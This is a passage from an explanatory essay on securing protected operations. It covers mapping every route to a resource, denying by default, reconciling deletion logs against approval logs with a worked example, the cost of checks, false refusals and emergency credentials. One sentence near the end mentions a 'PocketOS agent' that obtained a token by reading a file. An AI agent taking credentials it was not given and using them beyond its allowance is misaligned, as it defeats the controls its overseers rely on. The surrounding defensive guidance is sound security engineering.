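An owner can start by listing every route to the protected operation. Tracing these routes from the resource itself is better than relying on documentation, which covers only the routes somebody remembered. For a database, the list includes every role that can change the table, every key that can act in that role, and every address that accepts those keys, as well as engineers' consoles and overnight scripts. Supabase's *Securing your API* suggests keeping tables meant for outside use in a separate schema (a named group of tables), which makes the exposed part easier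 to identify.

The owner then removes old routes or sends them through the check. Some old routes will still have users, so it helps to look at who has called a route in the past month and to switch it off for an hour before removing it. Google's exemption list is a good model for old code that nobody has time to fix. It let development continue while one team controlled the exemptions, and the list shrank.

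Next comes denial by default, so that a route nobody thought about fails instead of working. This needn't be elaborate. Kern notes that in a small repository, a text search before each submission can be enough. The company with the chat page could search for files that import the model client:

```
grep -rl "model_client" --include="*.py" . | grep -v "safe_model.py"
```

This search should print only files the company has already approved. In the original example, it would have printed `summary_tool.py`. Like a Git hook, the search should run on the server. It would miss a program that contacts the provider without using the client.

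No list is certain to be complete, so the owner also needs to reconcile the number of operations with the number of checks. Suppose a company requires a permission check before anyone deletes a customer record. The check logs each decision with a request number, and the database logs each deletion with the same number if it has one. These are the invented totals for one week:

| Item | Count |
|---|---|
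| Requests checked | 12,610 |
| Requests refused | 460 |
| Requests approved | 12,150 |
| Approved requests that deleted nothing | 70 |
| Deletions with a matching approval | 12,080 |
| Deletions in the database's log | 12,480 |
| Deletions without an approval | 400 |

Some deletions were unchecked, even though there were more checks than deletions. Of the checks, 460 ended in refusal and another 70 approved requests that then failed, perhaps because the record had already gone, so none of these led to a deletion. If *D* is the number of deletions, *A* the number of approvals and *F* the number of approvals that deleted nothing, the number of unchecked deletions is *D* − (*A* − *F*), or 12,480 − (12,150 − 70) = 400. The checks therefore covered 12,080 of the 12,480 deletions, or 96.8%.

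Subtracting approvals from deletions would have given 330, which understates the gap because some approved requests failed. If 400 approved requests had failed that week, the two totals would have matched and the report would have shown no gap. The owner should therefore match individual request numbers instead of comparing totals.

The owner then has to explain the 400 deletions. Suppose the database's log shows that an overnight job that removes expired accounts made 310 of them, an old version of the mobile app made 65 through a forgotten endpoint, and an engineer at a database console made 25. The owner could change the job to call the check, or record it as an exemption with its own expected count. The owner should also remove the old endpoint and talk to the engineer about the 25 console deletions.

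Reconciling the log of approved commands with the database's log of deletions works only if both count the same thing. One approved command might delete a customer and 200 attached orders, so counting commands in one log and rows in the other would make 200 approved deletions look unchecked. Callers must also be unable to tamper with the database's log. Even then, reconciliation finds unchecked deletions only after they have happened, so it is a poor substitute for a backup.

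### Cost, false refusals and emergencies

How long a check takes depends mostly on whether it has to judge purpose. In Ge's measurements, verifying a signed token took less than 0.02 milliseconds, starting a sandbox about 1 millisecond, and writing a permanent log entry typically about 4. The judges used to assess purpose took a median of roughly half a second to three seconds. For an agent that takes 40 actions, the first three checks would add about a fifth of a second in total, while a judge would add between 20 seconds and two minutes.

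The work needed to build the check is a more serious objection. Google had to write safe replacements for dozens of browser functions and persuade tens of thousands of engineers to use them. Its security team then received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average, even in the early months. But Google keeps most of its code in one repository, builds it with the same tools and requires review of every change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adoption would take more effort elsewhere. A small company would do better to choose a framework that already has such protections than to build its own.

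An owner doesn't have to fix all the existing code at once. Kern reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 after its developers began favouring safer languages for new code, though most of the old code didn't change.

False refusals are a more serious objection, because people who meet too many of them try to turn the checks off. Even Ge's most lenient arrangement, with a 1.9% error rate, would have a 54% chance of wrongly stopping an agent at least once in 40 legitimate actions, if the errors were independent. If the judge examined only the two riskiest actions, the chance would be about 4%. Ge similarly recommends letting harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the judge. Somebody then has to decide which actions are harmless, and even reading a file can lead to harm, since that is how the PocketOS agent got its token.

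For operations that can be delayed, such as deletion, a grace period avoids much of this problem. It can't refuse the wrong person, and nobody has to work out why the caller wants to delete something. Delay is a bad fit for sending a payment or answering a question, which are meant to happen immediately.

Emergencies are the hardest case. A check at the resource can block an engineer who is trying to save it, particularly if the service that runs the check has failed. A company that has published patient records by mistake can't leave them online for 48 hours, though it can usually cut off access immediately and destroy the data later.

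The answer is to build an emergency route in advance. It could use a separate credential that expires after an hour, requires a second person's approval and alerts the rest of the team when anyone uses it. Google's safe types include a similar exception, a builder that accepts any value but that developers can use only after a security expert reviews the code. The emergency credential must not be in a file that a coding agent can read, and its approval records should be stored somewhere that still works when the main system is down. The owner's list should also include this route. If each of the engineer's 25 console deletions had received an emergency approval, the weekly reconciliation would have accounted for them.
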